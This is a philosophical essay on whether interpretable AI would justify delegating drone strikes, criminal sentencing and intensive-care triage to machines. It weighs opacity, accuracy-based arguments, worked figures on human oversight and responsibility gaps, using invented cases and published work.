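# Would interpretable AI make it permissible to delegate lethal, judicial and medical decisions?

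## Grave decisions, delegation and the kinds of explanation

A grave decision is one that can take away a person's life, liberty or health, such as a military strike, a prison sentence or a choice of treatment. Software based on artificial intelligence (AI) can produce an output for each of these. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) lists "donor organ will be given to another patient" and "target identified and engaged" as outputs, alongside a refused credit card. Many people think it wrong to let such an output settle the matter, and they often say this is because nobody can see how the system reached it. If that is their real objection, better methods for looking inside AI models could in time remove it. But they may have a different objection, such as that a machine should not settle these questions at all, which no amount of explanation would address.

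Three invented cases make the question concrete. An armed drone circles over a town where two forces are fighting, classifies a man on a roof as an enemy fighter, and fires on him. In a criminal court, a system reads the file of a woman guilty of robbery and sentences her to six years. In a hospital with one free intensive-care bed, two patients with failing lungs arrive within an hour of each other. A system gives the bed to one of them, and the other goes to an ordinary ward.

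The man on the roof has no chance to ask for an explanation. The woman can appeal, and her sentence, unlike the strike or the decision about the bed, is also a judgement of blame. In the hospital nobody has done anything wrong, and one patient will go without the bed whether a person or a machine chooses.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a decision, either outright or unless a human steps in. A court, for example, might use a system that recommends a six-year prison sentence. If the judge considers the recommendation along with the file and the lawyers' arguments, then sets the term herself, the output serves as advice and she has not fully delegated the decision. If the six-year sentence takes effect at a set time unless she objects, she holds a veto. If the output goes straight to the prison service, no human decides the sentence.

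Military writers describe this using the word "loop". In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch sorted weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that an operator oversees and can override (on the loop), and those that select and attack targets with no human input (out of the loop). DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the picture is appealing as a simplified way to relate people to an automated process. But these categories record only the human's place in the process. An operator who must press a button before each strike, with only the software's verdict to go on, is in the loop and has still handed over the decision. Human Rights Watch partly recognised this problem, since it counted a weapon with a human overseer as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon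 was effectively out of the loop. A judge who has sixty recommended prison terms to approve in a morning is in much the same position.

The content of a system's output also matters. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people should avoid systems that largely replace a decision and leave humans to check the result, but may use even opaque systems in a supporting role when the stakes are high. A hospital system that names the patient who gets the bed replaces the doctor's decision. One that estimates how many days each patient would need on a ventilator informs her decision, which she can still explain as her own.

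People can delegate lethal decisions to machines whose workings are well understood. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) follows the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense in defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention. That definition covers anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals of radar stations. Such weapons have been in service for decades, most of them without AI, and their makers know well how they work.

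### Secrecy and complexity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave one output and not another. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. Suppose the court's system is a points table that adds a set number of months for a weapon and for each earlier conviction. Any clerk could follow it, but the company that owns the table will not publish it, so the woman learns only that "the system" has set six years. Müller calls this shallow opacity, where someone with power over the decision could find out the reasons but does not pass them on. An order to disclose the table would end the problem.

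Complexity is different because it remains after disclosure. The drone's developers could hand over every file they have, and still nobody, including the developers, could tell from them why it fired. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes this kind of opacity as statistical inference that is hard for lay people, and often experts, to understand.

The reason lies in how people make neural networks, the type of program behind most advanced AI. A neural network turns its input, say a camera image, into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer's numbers give the answer, such as "fighter" or "not a fighter". No programmer chooses the weights. They start random, and a training procedure compares the network's answers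 with the right ones and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge number of examples until the network does the task well. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. He points out that a character in a video game speaks a line because a human programmed it in, but that inside a model that generates text there are only "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

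According to Buijsman, neural networks are hard to understand both because they perform too many operations for anyone to survey and because no single operation represents anything in human terms. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would still not know why one patient was denied a bed. As a result, developers generally cannot foresee mistakes from the design and find them through extensive testing instead. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

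Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. A weapon that its engineer understands may baffle a soldier without technical training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on military AI, adds the case of a system allowed to rewrite its own program during operation, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for opacity that even experts could not possibly remove, however hard they tried.

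Researchers disagree about whether the opacity of large neural networks is of that permanent kind. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, and also the name of the research that aims at this understanding. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, still reported that the leading developers admit they do not fully understand their models. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported replies to the essay. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research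 Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay little more than a hunch. The two sides may be measuring different things. Researchers could know what most units respond to without knowing how they combine to produce a particular output, and Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations is an open question. Still, the opacity that people complain of today could shrink a good deal, which raises the question of how much of their complaint would remain.

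### Stated reason, causal account, justification

Someone who asks "Why six years?" may want any of several kinds of explanation. Suppose the court's system prints a stated reason under the sentence, that the term reflects two earlier convictions. This may or may not be true. Engineers then change the woman's file one entry at a time. Deleting the convictions leaves the term at six years, but changing her postcode to one across the river reduces it to four. A causal account, which describes the internal process that produced the output, would therefore have to include the postcode and not the convictions.

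Suppose also that she held a knife to the shopkeeper's throat, and that six years is the standard sentence for such a robbery under the law and settled judicial practice. Then the sentence has a justification, meaning considerations that make it defensible whatever process produced it. But the system neither used those considerations nor printed them. Its sentence is right by luck, and it may give the next defendant from her street six years for a much less serious crime.

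Müller holds that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification based on reasons, not merely a causal explanation. If so, interpretability research could succeed completely and still not give the woman what she asked for. It would still help her, since a lawyer who can prove the role of the postcode has good grounds for an appeal.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and it can look convincing without being faithful. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard methods for explaining networks give plausible-looking explanations even for networks whose weights are still random, and which have therefore learned nothing to explain.

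As Vaassen notes in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), people rely on judges and committees without any deeper understanding of how their brains work. They expect a judge to give reasons that others can examine and dispute, not a causal account of her decision. The objection that nobody can see inside the machine would therefore, on its own, rule out human judges too. Anyone who raises it has to identify what a human judge offers that the machine lacks.

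### The fully explained system

We can test whether an objection to delegation depends on opacity by imagining a fully explained system, one whose every decision comes with a true, complete and understandable causal account. Everything else, including the error rate and the people around the system, stays the same. If the objection is as strong against this system as against the opaque one, it does not depend on opacity.

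One worry is that the court's system punishes people for where they live without anyone noticing. A full account of how it reached each sentence would expose this. The remaining complaint would be about the use of postcodes, which engineers can act on and which would apply equally to a prejudiced judge. But a perfect record of how the drone's software got from the camera image to the shot would not answer someone who holds that no machine should choose which human beings die. That objection, usually put in terms of human dignity, has to be addressed separately. The hospital case is harder. The family of the patient who lost the bed may protest that nobody answers for the choice. This is the worry about a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrong for which no human can fairly be held responsible. A full account might trace the result to a person's choice, or only to a training procedure.

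Writers on explanation also use the reverse thought experiment, in which the outcomes are perfect but the explanations are missing. Buijsman reports Lazar's argument from democratic legitimacy that even optimal outcomes would not make it acceptable to exercise power over people through systems they cannot understand. Abiri likewise calls opacity a defect of legitimacy regardless of a system's measured accuracy. These objections would still apply if the results were perfect, but would lose most of their force if the system were fully explained. Opacity is therefore the reason, or a large part of it, that the people who hold them object.

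Predictability is separate from explanation. Wood argues that a soldier who can reliably foresee when a simple autonomous weapon will and will not work may not need its choices explained. An explanation given with the decision does not let a commander know beforehand what the drone will do in the next town, and it comes too late for the man on the roof.

The test has limits. An objection can rest on several grounds at once. Someone may oppose machine sentencing both because a defendant cannot contest reasons she never sees and because a judge ought to face the person being imprisoned. Full explanation would remove only the first ground, so the person would still object, but this would not show that their concern about opacity was insincere. Explanation may also be necessary but not sufficient, just as acceptable surgery requires both the patient's consent and a competent surgeon. For example,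 *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the disarmament group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement of explicability as one part of a response to autonomy in weapons. To catch such cases, one also has to run the test in reverse, by supplying everything else an objector wants and then removing the explanation. Finally, it may be impossible to build a system whose explanations are both complete and understandable. A complete account of billions of operations may be too long for any human to take in, and a version short enough to grasp may leave out the part that mattered. Imagining such a system would still help to sort objections.

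Objections also differ in whether better technology could answer them. A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva recalled that the early case against "killer robots" ranged from the claim that robots cannot discriminate between targets to the idea of a human right to be killed only by other humans. Better sensors and software could in principle make the first claim false, but they would not affect the second. Objections of the first kind support waiting, perhaps for a long time, while those of the second kind would support a permanent ban if sound. Most complaints about opacity are of the first kind, unless Müller's deep opacity turns out to be common, but they are still serious for a patient who needs the bed tonight.

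Finally, a moral reason against an act does not by itself make the act impermissible, because other considerations can outweigh it. Buijsman treats the lack of an explanation this way, as a strong reason to look for another arrangement but perhaps not an immediate ground for rejecting a system. If the opaque hospital system saved noticeably more patients than the doctors do, and no explainable system came close, the lack of an explanation would still count against using it but might be outweighed. Some objections are meant as vetoes, however, and a person who believes in a right not to be killed by a machine will probably not give it up for better accuracy. How much a reason weighs can also depend on the setting, since a court can usually adjourn for a month while somebody works out an explanation, but an intensive-care ward cannot.

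## The argument that accuracy matters and explanation does not

Several philosophers hold that opacity is not a good objection to using AI for grave decisions. On their view, two patients waiting for one intensive-care bed should care about how often the system makes the right choice, and nobody needs to know how it chooses. If these philosophers are correct, a fully explained system is no better than an opaque one with the same error rate.

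### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that good results justify a procedure. Buijsman reads it as a version of the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure is just if it reaches the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, where defence lawyers, impartial judges and the open presentation of evidence are justified because they help courts convict the guilty and free the innocent. By this standard, a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces is more just.

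The next premise is that people can know something works without knowing how. The ethicist Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports his examples before answering him. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London adds that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk. A convincing explanation can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

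Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and this distinction weakens the comparison with drugs. Lithium lacks only the second kind of explanation. A psychiatrist can still explain why she prescribed it to a particular patient by citing the diagnosis and the trials. If an opaque system chooses the drug, that explanation is missing too. London's defenders can answer that experienced doctors also adjust treatments for age or other illnesses without being able to reconstruct how they did so. But this answer may not apply to courts. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

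Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer computational reliabilism, a theory of when to trust a black box algorithm. Suppose a hospital uses a program, which they name dose-AI, to calculate chemotherapy doses. The staff have good grounds to believe that a dose is right if dose-AI is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A lucky streak is not enough, because it gives little reason to trust the next dose. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program. Developers compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects the real subject or only a quirk of the model. They also look at its record in use and ask experts to judge it. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical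 test but would still fail expert review, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of crime.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation methods remove opacity. Developers often explain a network by adding a second program, for example one that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The user must then trust the second program, which may be as opaque as the network.

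Another premise is that people want explanations as a means to other ends, which they can achieve more directly. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who call for it mistake one possible solution for the problem. A doctor who wants grounds for believing an output can get them from the system's reliability. According to Buijsman, Krishnan's answer to a court that fears discrimination is that the distribution of outcomes will reveal it and that engineers have ways to correct it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* supports her by observing that researchers have already found bias in systems nobody could explain.

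In the robbery case, a table of average sentences by district could show that people from one side of the river get longer terms, but not whether the defendant's postcode added two years to her sentence. Krishnan's method is therefore more useful to a regulator than to a defendant. Whether the defendant has a claim to an explanation is a separate question.

### One standard for people and machines

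The remaining premise is that we should hold machines and humans to the same standard. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand more transparency from machines than from humans apply a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues also remarked, in a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that humans are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A judge in a bad mood may give a sentence of six years instead of five, and she can write an equally well-reasoned judgment for either.

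Günther and Kasirzadeh disagree and defend a double standard. At least two differences between people and machines support one. A prejudiced judge affects the defendants in her own courtroom, and an appeal court can compare her sentences with those of her colleagues. If every court in the country uses the same system, its faults recur everywhere and there are no other courts' sentences to compare. People also have a fair idea of how other people go wrong. Hospitals plan their rotas around the fact that doctors miss things at the end of a night shift, but machines can fail in ways nobody planned for, such as a car braking for the moon.

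Because of these two differences, a machine's errors can spread further and are harder to foresee, but this doesn't show that machines are less accurate. Someone who thinks accuracy matters and explanation does not can accept this and ask for more testing. The double standard may then mean requiring stronger proof of accuracy from machines than from people, rather than requiring explanations.

### Engineers and commanders

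Wood makes a narrower argument about weapons. He grants that explanations help the engineers who design a system and those who investigate after it has done something unwanted, but he doubts that they help the people who send it into battle. If the drone over the town is unsupervised, nobody will read its explanation when it fires. It could not give a useful one beforehand either, because its choice will depend on angles, light and temperatures that no one yet knows, and a list of every combination would be too long to read. If an operator is watching, she may have only seconds. A short explanation is likely to omit the details that lead to mistakes, and a full one will overload her.

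Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. Armies might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, and so cut back the long training with a particular machine that teaches an operator when to distrust it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which Wood wrote with Andrew Rebera, compares that knowledge to an animal handler's feel for her animal.

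Wood and Rebera would by default leave even an accurate opaque system unused unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. They imagine a commander who faces so many threats that she will soon be unable to judge them all well. She might let an opaque system shoot at incoming missiles and unmanned aircraft, and decide about the other targets herself.

The line between engineers and commanders is also less sharp than Wood's argument suggests. If an explanation shows engineers that the drone classifies anyone carrying a long object as a fighter, the commander can keep the drone away from a town where farmers carry hoes, even if she never reads the explanation herself. Wood and Rebera accept that explainability can help commanders set such limits.

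Wood observes that missile-defence systems can already shoot down fast piloted aircraft without human oversight, and that critics of autonomous weapons rarely object to them. He attributes this to the systems' defensive role. But these systems mostly rely on an object's speed and heading, which anyone can understand, so the lack of protest is poor evidence that people would accept an opaque weapon.

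### Whether explanation costs accuracy

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that an explainable system will be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be such a trade-off. She wants developers to build models that people can read directly, rather than find better ways to explain opaque ones. This avoids Durán and Jongsma's objection to explaining one program with another, because no second program is needed. Hatherley and colleagues summarise her reasons. Simpler models can perform about as well as deep networks when the data are meaningful entries in a table. Developers who understand their model can also see what is wrong with the data and improve the next version, which may increase accuracy more than a cleverer algorithm would. Rudin would therefore bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model does as well.

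Buijsman reports that several empirical studies found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. This fits Rudin's claim that the trade-off is not necessary, but it does not rule out a trade-off in some cases. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note that simple, understandable models are hard to build for unstructured data such as text and images, but Rudin and a co-author point to image-recognition models that developers made more interpretable without a significant loss of accuracy.

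The three cases differ in how easily a readable model could replace an opaque one. A court file contains entries such as age, weapon and earlier convictions, and a readable points system might predict reoffending from these as well as a neural network does. The drone works from camera images, for which a readable model is much harder to make. Hospitals have both kinds of data, blood values as well as scans. London's argument is weakest where Rudin's alternative is available, because rejecting an opaque model then loses no accuracy.

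### Opaque advice in human hands

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but argues that an accurate system does not necessarily produce good results. In hospitals and courts, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output. Some people ignore correct advice, and others show overreliance, which means following a wrong output when they could have noticed the error. In one study he cites, professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with a more accurate assistant than with a less accurate one. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar reply to London, adding that doctors may refuse to use a system they cannot understand.

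A formula makes the point exact. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *r* the share of its right outputs that people accept, and *w* the share of its wrong outputs that they accept. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

The first product counts right outputs that people accept, and the second counts wrong outputs that they reject. The formula assumes only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one ends up with the right one.

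In an invented example, doctors must decide whether each of 1,000 patients needs intensive care tonight. An opaque system is right about 92% of the patients. Doctors have trouble telling its right outputs from its wrong ones, so they accept 85% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A second system explains its outputs but is right about only 88% of the patients. Its explanations let doctors recognise good advice, so they accept 95% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones.

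| Arrangement | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Right decisions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system, doctors decide | 782 of 920 | 16 of 80 | 798 | 0.798 |
| Explained system, doctors decide | 836 of 880 | 60 of 120 | 896 | 0.896 |
| Opaque system acts alone | 920 of 920 | 0 of 80 | 920 | 0.920 |

When doctors make the decisions, the explained system leads to 98 more correct ones than the opaque system, despite being less accurate. This result assumes that explanations change what doctors do. If doctors treated both systems' outputs the same way, the explained system's final accuracy would be 0.772, lower than the opaque system's. Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have made little or no difference to how people rely on AI, although a few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have reduced overreliance. He suspects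 that most current methods fail because they do not improve people's understanding of the system.

His second argument from results is that explanations can help correct mistakes discovered later. If a hospital can find out why its system wrongly refused someone the bed, it can try to correct the fault, and the system improves over the years. He admits that such repairs are still difficult, because changing one part of a network can have unforeseen effects elsewhere.

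Developers cannot yet properly explain their most advanced AI systems, so a strict rule requiring explanation would keep those systems out of hospitals. Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI in a supporting role, so that people can explain the final decision even if they cannot explain the AI. One of his examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor orders the tests and can explain her diagnosis from the results without mentioning the AI. In another example, an insurance company lets software approve claims on its own and sends every other claim to an employee, who assesses it without AI help, so anyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it.

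The insurance arrangement works because approving a claim harms nobody who would want to contest it. An army could copy it by letting a drone decide on its own to hold fire but never to shoot. The hospital with one free bed could not, because giving the bed to one patient denies it to the other.

### Removing the human

So far a human has made the decision. Under full delegation nobody rejects any outputs, so *r* and *w* both equal 1 and final accuracy is *a*. The opaque system acting alone is right about 920 patients, more than under either arrangement with doctors. When doctors oversee it, they overturn 138 right outputs and catch 16 wrong ones.

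Oversight improves on the system acting alone only if people catch more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) is greater than *a* × (1 − *r*). Even if the doctors caught all 80 of the opaque system's errors, they would do more harm than good by overturning more than 80 of its 920 right outputs, or about 8.7%. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate, and is about 1% for a system that is right 99% of the time.

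This reverses Buijsman's first argument. If people handle opaque advice badly, one remedy is to explain the advice and another is to take people out of the decision. Someone who cares only about results should choose whichever works better, and on these figures that means removing the doctors. For the explained system to do as well, the doctors would have to spot 84 of its 120 errors instead of 60. Buijsman acknowledges that if an opaque system gives better results despite all these difficulties, then results provide no argument against it.

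Explanation could still improve results in another way, because a system that scores 92% in tests may do worse elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system used in cancer care, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem mainly because it threatens systems' reliability in new settings and affects how doctors and machines decide together. If the opaque system's accuracy fell below 89.6% at a new hospital while the explained arrangement held steady, the opaque system would no longer be the more accurate option, and with no doctor checking its outputs, it might take months for anyone to notice. Engineers who understood the system might predict the drop. Regular testing at each hospital might also detect it, but only after some patients had been harmed.

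Few defenders of opaque AI conclude that the most accurate system should decide alone. Durán and Jongsma want to keep humans in the loop and think it undesirable for algorithms to replace doctors altogether. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends only the use of rigorously tested tools, at least those that pose lower risks. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against unexplainable medical AI as a whole. If accuracy were all that mattered, there would be no reason for these limits. Durán and Jongsma defend theirs by arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

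### What counts as a right answer

Their example is an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some cautious doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the warning, and greater accuracy would not settle which risk to take. Similarly, a system that ranks cancer treatments by survival may predict perfectly and still recommend the wrong one for a patient who would rather suffer less than live longer.

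A system can also make accurate predictions that are a poor guide to the decision at hand. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia better than simpler models did, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. The network's predictions were right for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in serious danger. Supporters of interpretable models cite the case because anyone who could read the model would have noticed the odd result. Supporters of accuracy can reply that the hospital should have tested the system on the decision it would be used for.

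The man on the roof either was or was not a fighter, although it may be impossible to find out after the strike. But a single error rate leaves out what matters most, which is the kind of error. A drone that is wrong 8% of the time might be sparing fighters or killing civilians. Wood assumes that armies acting in good faith will set their systems to kill fewer civilians, even if that means sparing more fighters. That setting reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, which can't be derived from an accuracy score.

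Sentencing is harder still. Rawls's idea suits a verdict, because the defendant did or did not rob the shop. Once the court has convicted her, no agreed fact makes six years right and five years wrong. Developers could score the system against past sentences, but then it would count as accurate to the extent that it copied judges, including their prejudices, and it could never score better than they did. They could instead check whether offenders commit new crimes, but preventing crime is only one purpose of punishment, and the sentence itself affects the result, since someone in prison cannot rob shops. Buijsman argues that in social decisions generally, an AI's output changes the situation it was meant to assess, which makes its accuracy hard to define.

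Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, think an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this matters more than transparency about how it reached the decision. In diagnosis, a hospital can partly do without such reasons, because a biopsy will show whether the system was right. No comparable test exists for a prison sentence, because whether six years is the right sentence depends entirely on the reasons for it. A court that gives up those reasons in exchange for accuracy therefore has no way to tell whether its sentences are accurate.

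## Whether explanation restores responsibility for a machine's decision

A system that is right about 920 of 1,000 patients is wrong about 80. If one of those 80 dies because the intensive-care bed went to someone else, the family will want to know who is to blame. The doctors may reply that they did not make the decision, and the engineers that they could not have known the system would get it wrong. If both excuses hold, no one is to blame, and there is a responsibility gap. Since the engineers' excuse is ignorance, better explanations of the system's decisions might close the gap.

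### How the gap arises

On a common view, it is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she knew, or could have known, the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied this view to machines that learn. He observes that the maker of an ordinary machine is responsible if it departs from its specification, and that otherwise the operator is responsible, because she can learn from the manual what to expect. For example, people blame the maker if a candle explodes, but they blame whoever lit it if it burns normally and sets the house on fire.

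Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Neither could predict or control what it did, so Matthias concludes that neither is responsible.

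His argument combines opacity with learning during use, and interpretability would help only with opacity. If a neural network's weights stay fixed after training, perfect interpretability would let engineers read what it has learned. But the Mars vehicle keeps learning as it drives, so engineers still could not know what it will have learned by next week, because that depends on ground it has not yet crossed.

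Matthias also considers the reply that makers at least know how often their systems fail. He answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. This seems too quick. A surgeon may know that one in ten patients will die from an operation without knowing which, and we can still blame her if the operation was unnecessary. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warning of its dangers.

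Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should be held responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime. He argued that it should not be the designers, because they built the weapon to make its own choices, or the commanding officer, who did not choose the target, and that punishing the machine itself makes no sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

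In Sparrow's example, the weapon has reasons for the killing, but none that could justify it. Investigators could know all of these reasons and still find nobody to blame, because Sparrow holds that the machine made the choice. Explanation therefore answers Matthias's argument better than it answers Sparrow's.

### The drone, opaque and explained

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which AI can undermine:

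- Culpability means deserving blame for wrongdoing.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people.
- Public accountability is the duty of officials to do so before a public forum.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals from now on.

They hold that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary to close these gaps. The drone case shows why this is true of culpability.

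Suppose the man on the roof was a civilian holding a length of pipe. If the drone is opaque, investigators learn only that it classified him as a fighter. They can still blame developers who hid bad test results, or a commander who knew the drone was unpredictable in towns and sent it anyway. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, the commander's conscious decision to deploy it can make her culpable even if nobody can explain what the drone did. But if the tests were thorough and her precautions were reasonable, nobody seems to be to blame, although investigators can't rule out that a careless design choice caused his death.

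Now suppose the drone's decisions can be fully explained. Its records show that it treats any long object at shoulder height as a rifle and gives almost no weight to anything else. This explanation comes after the shot, so it gave the commander no control over it. But the same kind of records would have been available during testing, and engineers could have used them to find the rule before the army bought the drone. If they did not look, that is a new fault. If they found the rule and told the commander, and she still sent the drone into a town full of building sites, she can't plead ignorance.

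| | Opaque drone | Fully explained drone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To blame for poor testing or for hiding results | Also to blame for a bad rule that they found, or should have found, in the test records |
| Commander | To blame for knowingly sending out an unpredictable weapon | Also to blame for sending it where she knew its rule would fail |
| Operator with time to stop the shot | To blame for ignoring signs that the man was a civilian | Also to blame for ignoring an explanation that revealed the mistake |
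| Nobody | Deaths that follow thorough tests and reasonable precautions | Deaths from circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |

Explanation increases the blame people can deserve, because it increases what they know or ought to know. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human being who must answer for the consequences. He similarly argues that an audit trail supplies the evidence against a commander rather than excusing her. This could tempt commanders not to read the records, and an army that wanted to prevent that would have to treat deliberate ignorance as a fault too.

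The case in the bottom row of the table can still arise with interpretable AI. Perhaps a reflection, the shadow of a chimney and the man's posture combined into a pattern that no test had included. A complete explanation would show exactly how this led to the shot and that nobody was at fault, so it would confirm the responsibility gap.

### Answering for a decision

Full explanation helps more with moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a neural network for a diagnosis and cannot tell her patient why it reached that diagnosis. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues for explanation in such cases, because closing a responsibility gap often requires a human in the loop who is directly responsible for the particular decision. A person is responsible for a decision only if she knows enough about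 it, so she needs an explanation, and the most suitable kind is often one that gives reasons.

In the hospital, the system might report that one patient will probably recover after three days on a ventilator and that the other probably won't recover. The doctor can check this against the scans, and if she agrees, she can defend the choice as her own. She could not do that with a list of the billion multiplications the system performed. If the system truthfully reports that a patient's postcode determined its choice, she has a reason to overrule it.

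This argument applies to systems that advise a doctor. If the system allocates the bed by itself, no doctor is there to adopt or reject its reasons. The answer to the title question of a 2024 article in *AI & Society*, "Is explainable AI responsible AI?", therefore depends on who receives the explanation and when.

Someone may still owe an answer for a decision that no human made. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who want supervision. She neither made nor foresaw these refusals, but the students can still demand an answer from her because protecting their supervision is part of her role. She may justify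 the pattern, or admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. Baum and colleagues call this duty to answer "strict moral answerability", strict because it does not depend on fault.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough. The commander could not have saved the man on the roof at the moment of the shot, but she had decided where to send the drone and what to forbid it to do. On Kiener's view, she therefore owes the man's family an answer even if she did nothing wrong.

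Baum and colleagues add that people have a right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct what the machine did. The commander of an opaque drone must therefore also answer to the family of someone it kills, though she can describe only her orders, the tests and her precautions. The family would still not know why the drone took their relative for a fighter.

Public accountability requires more than an explanation of the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research showing that automation moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private companies. They also cite private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. In the robbery case, a full account of the sentencing system would show that the woman's postcode added two years, but not who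 decided to include postcodes, whether anyone in government approved this, or which agency supplied the data. To answer her, the court would also need the contracts and the minutes of meetings.

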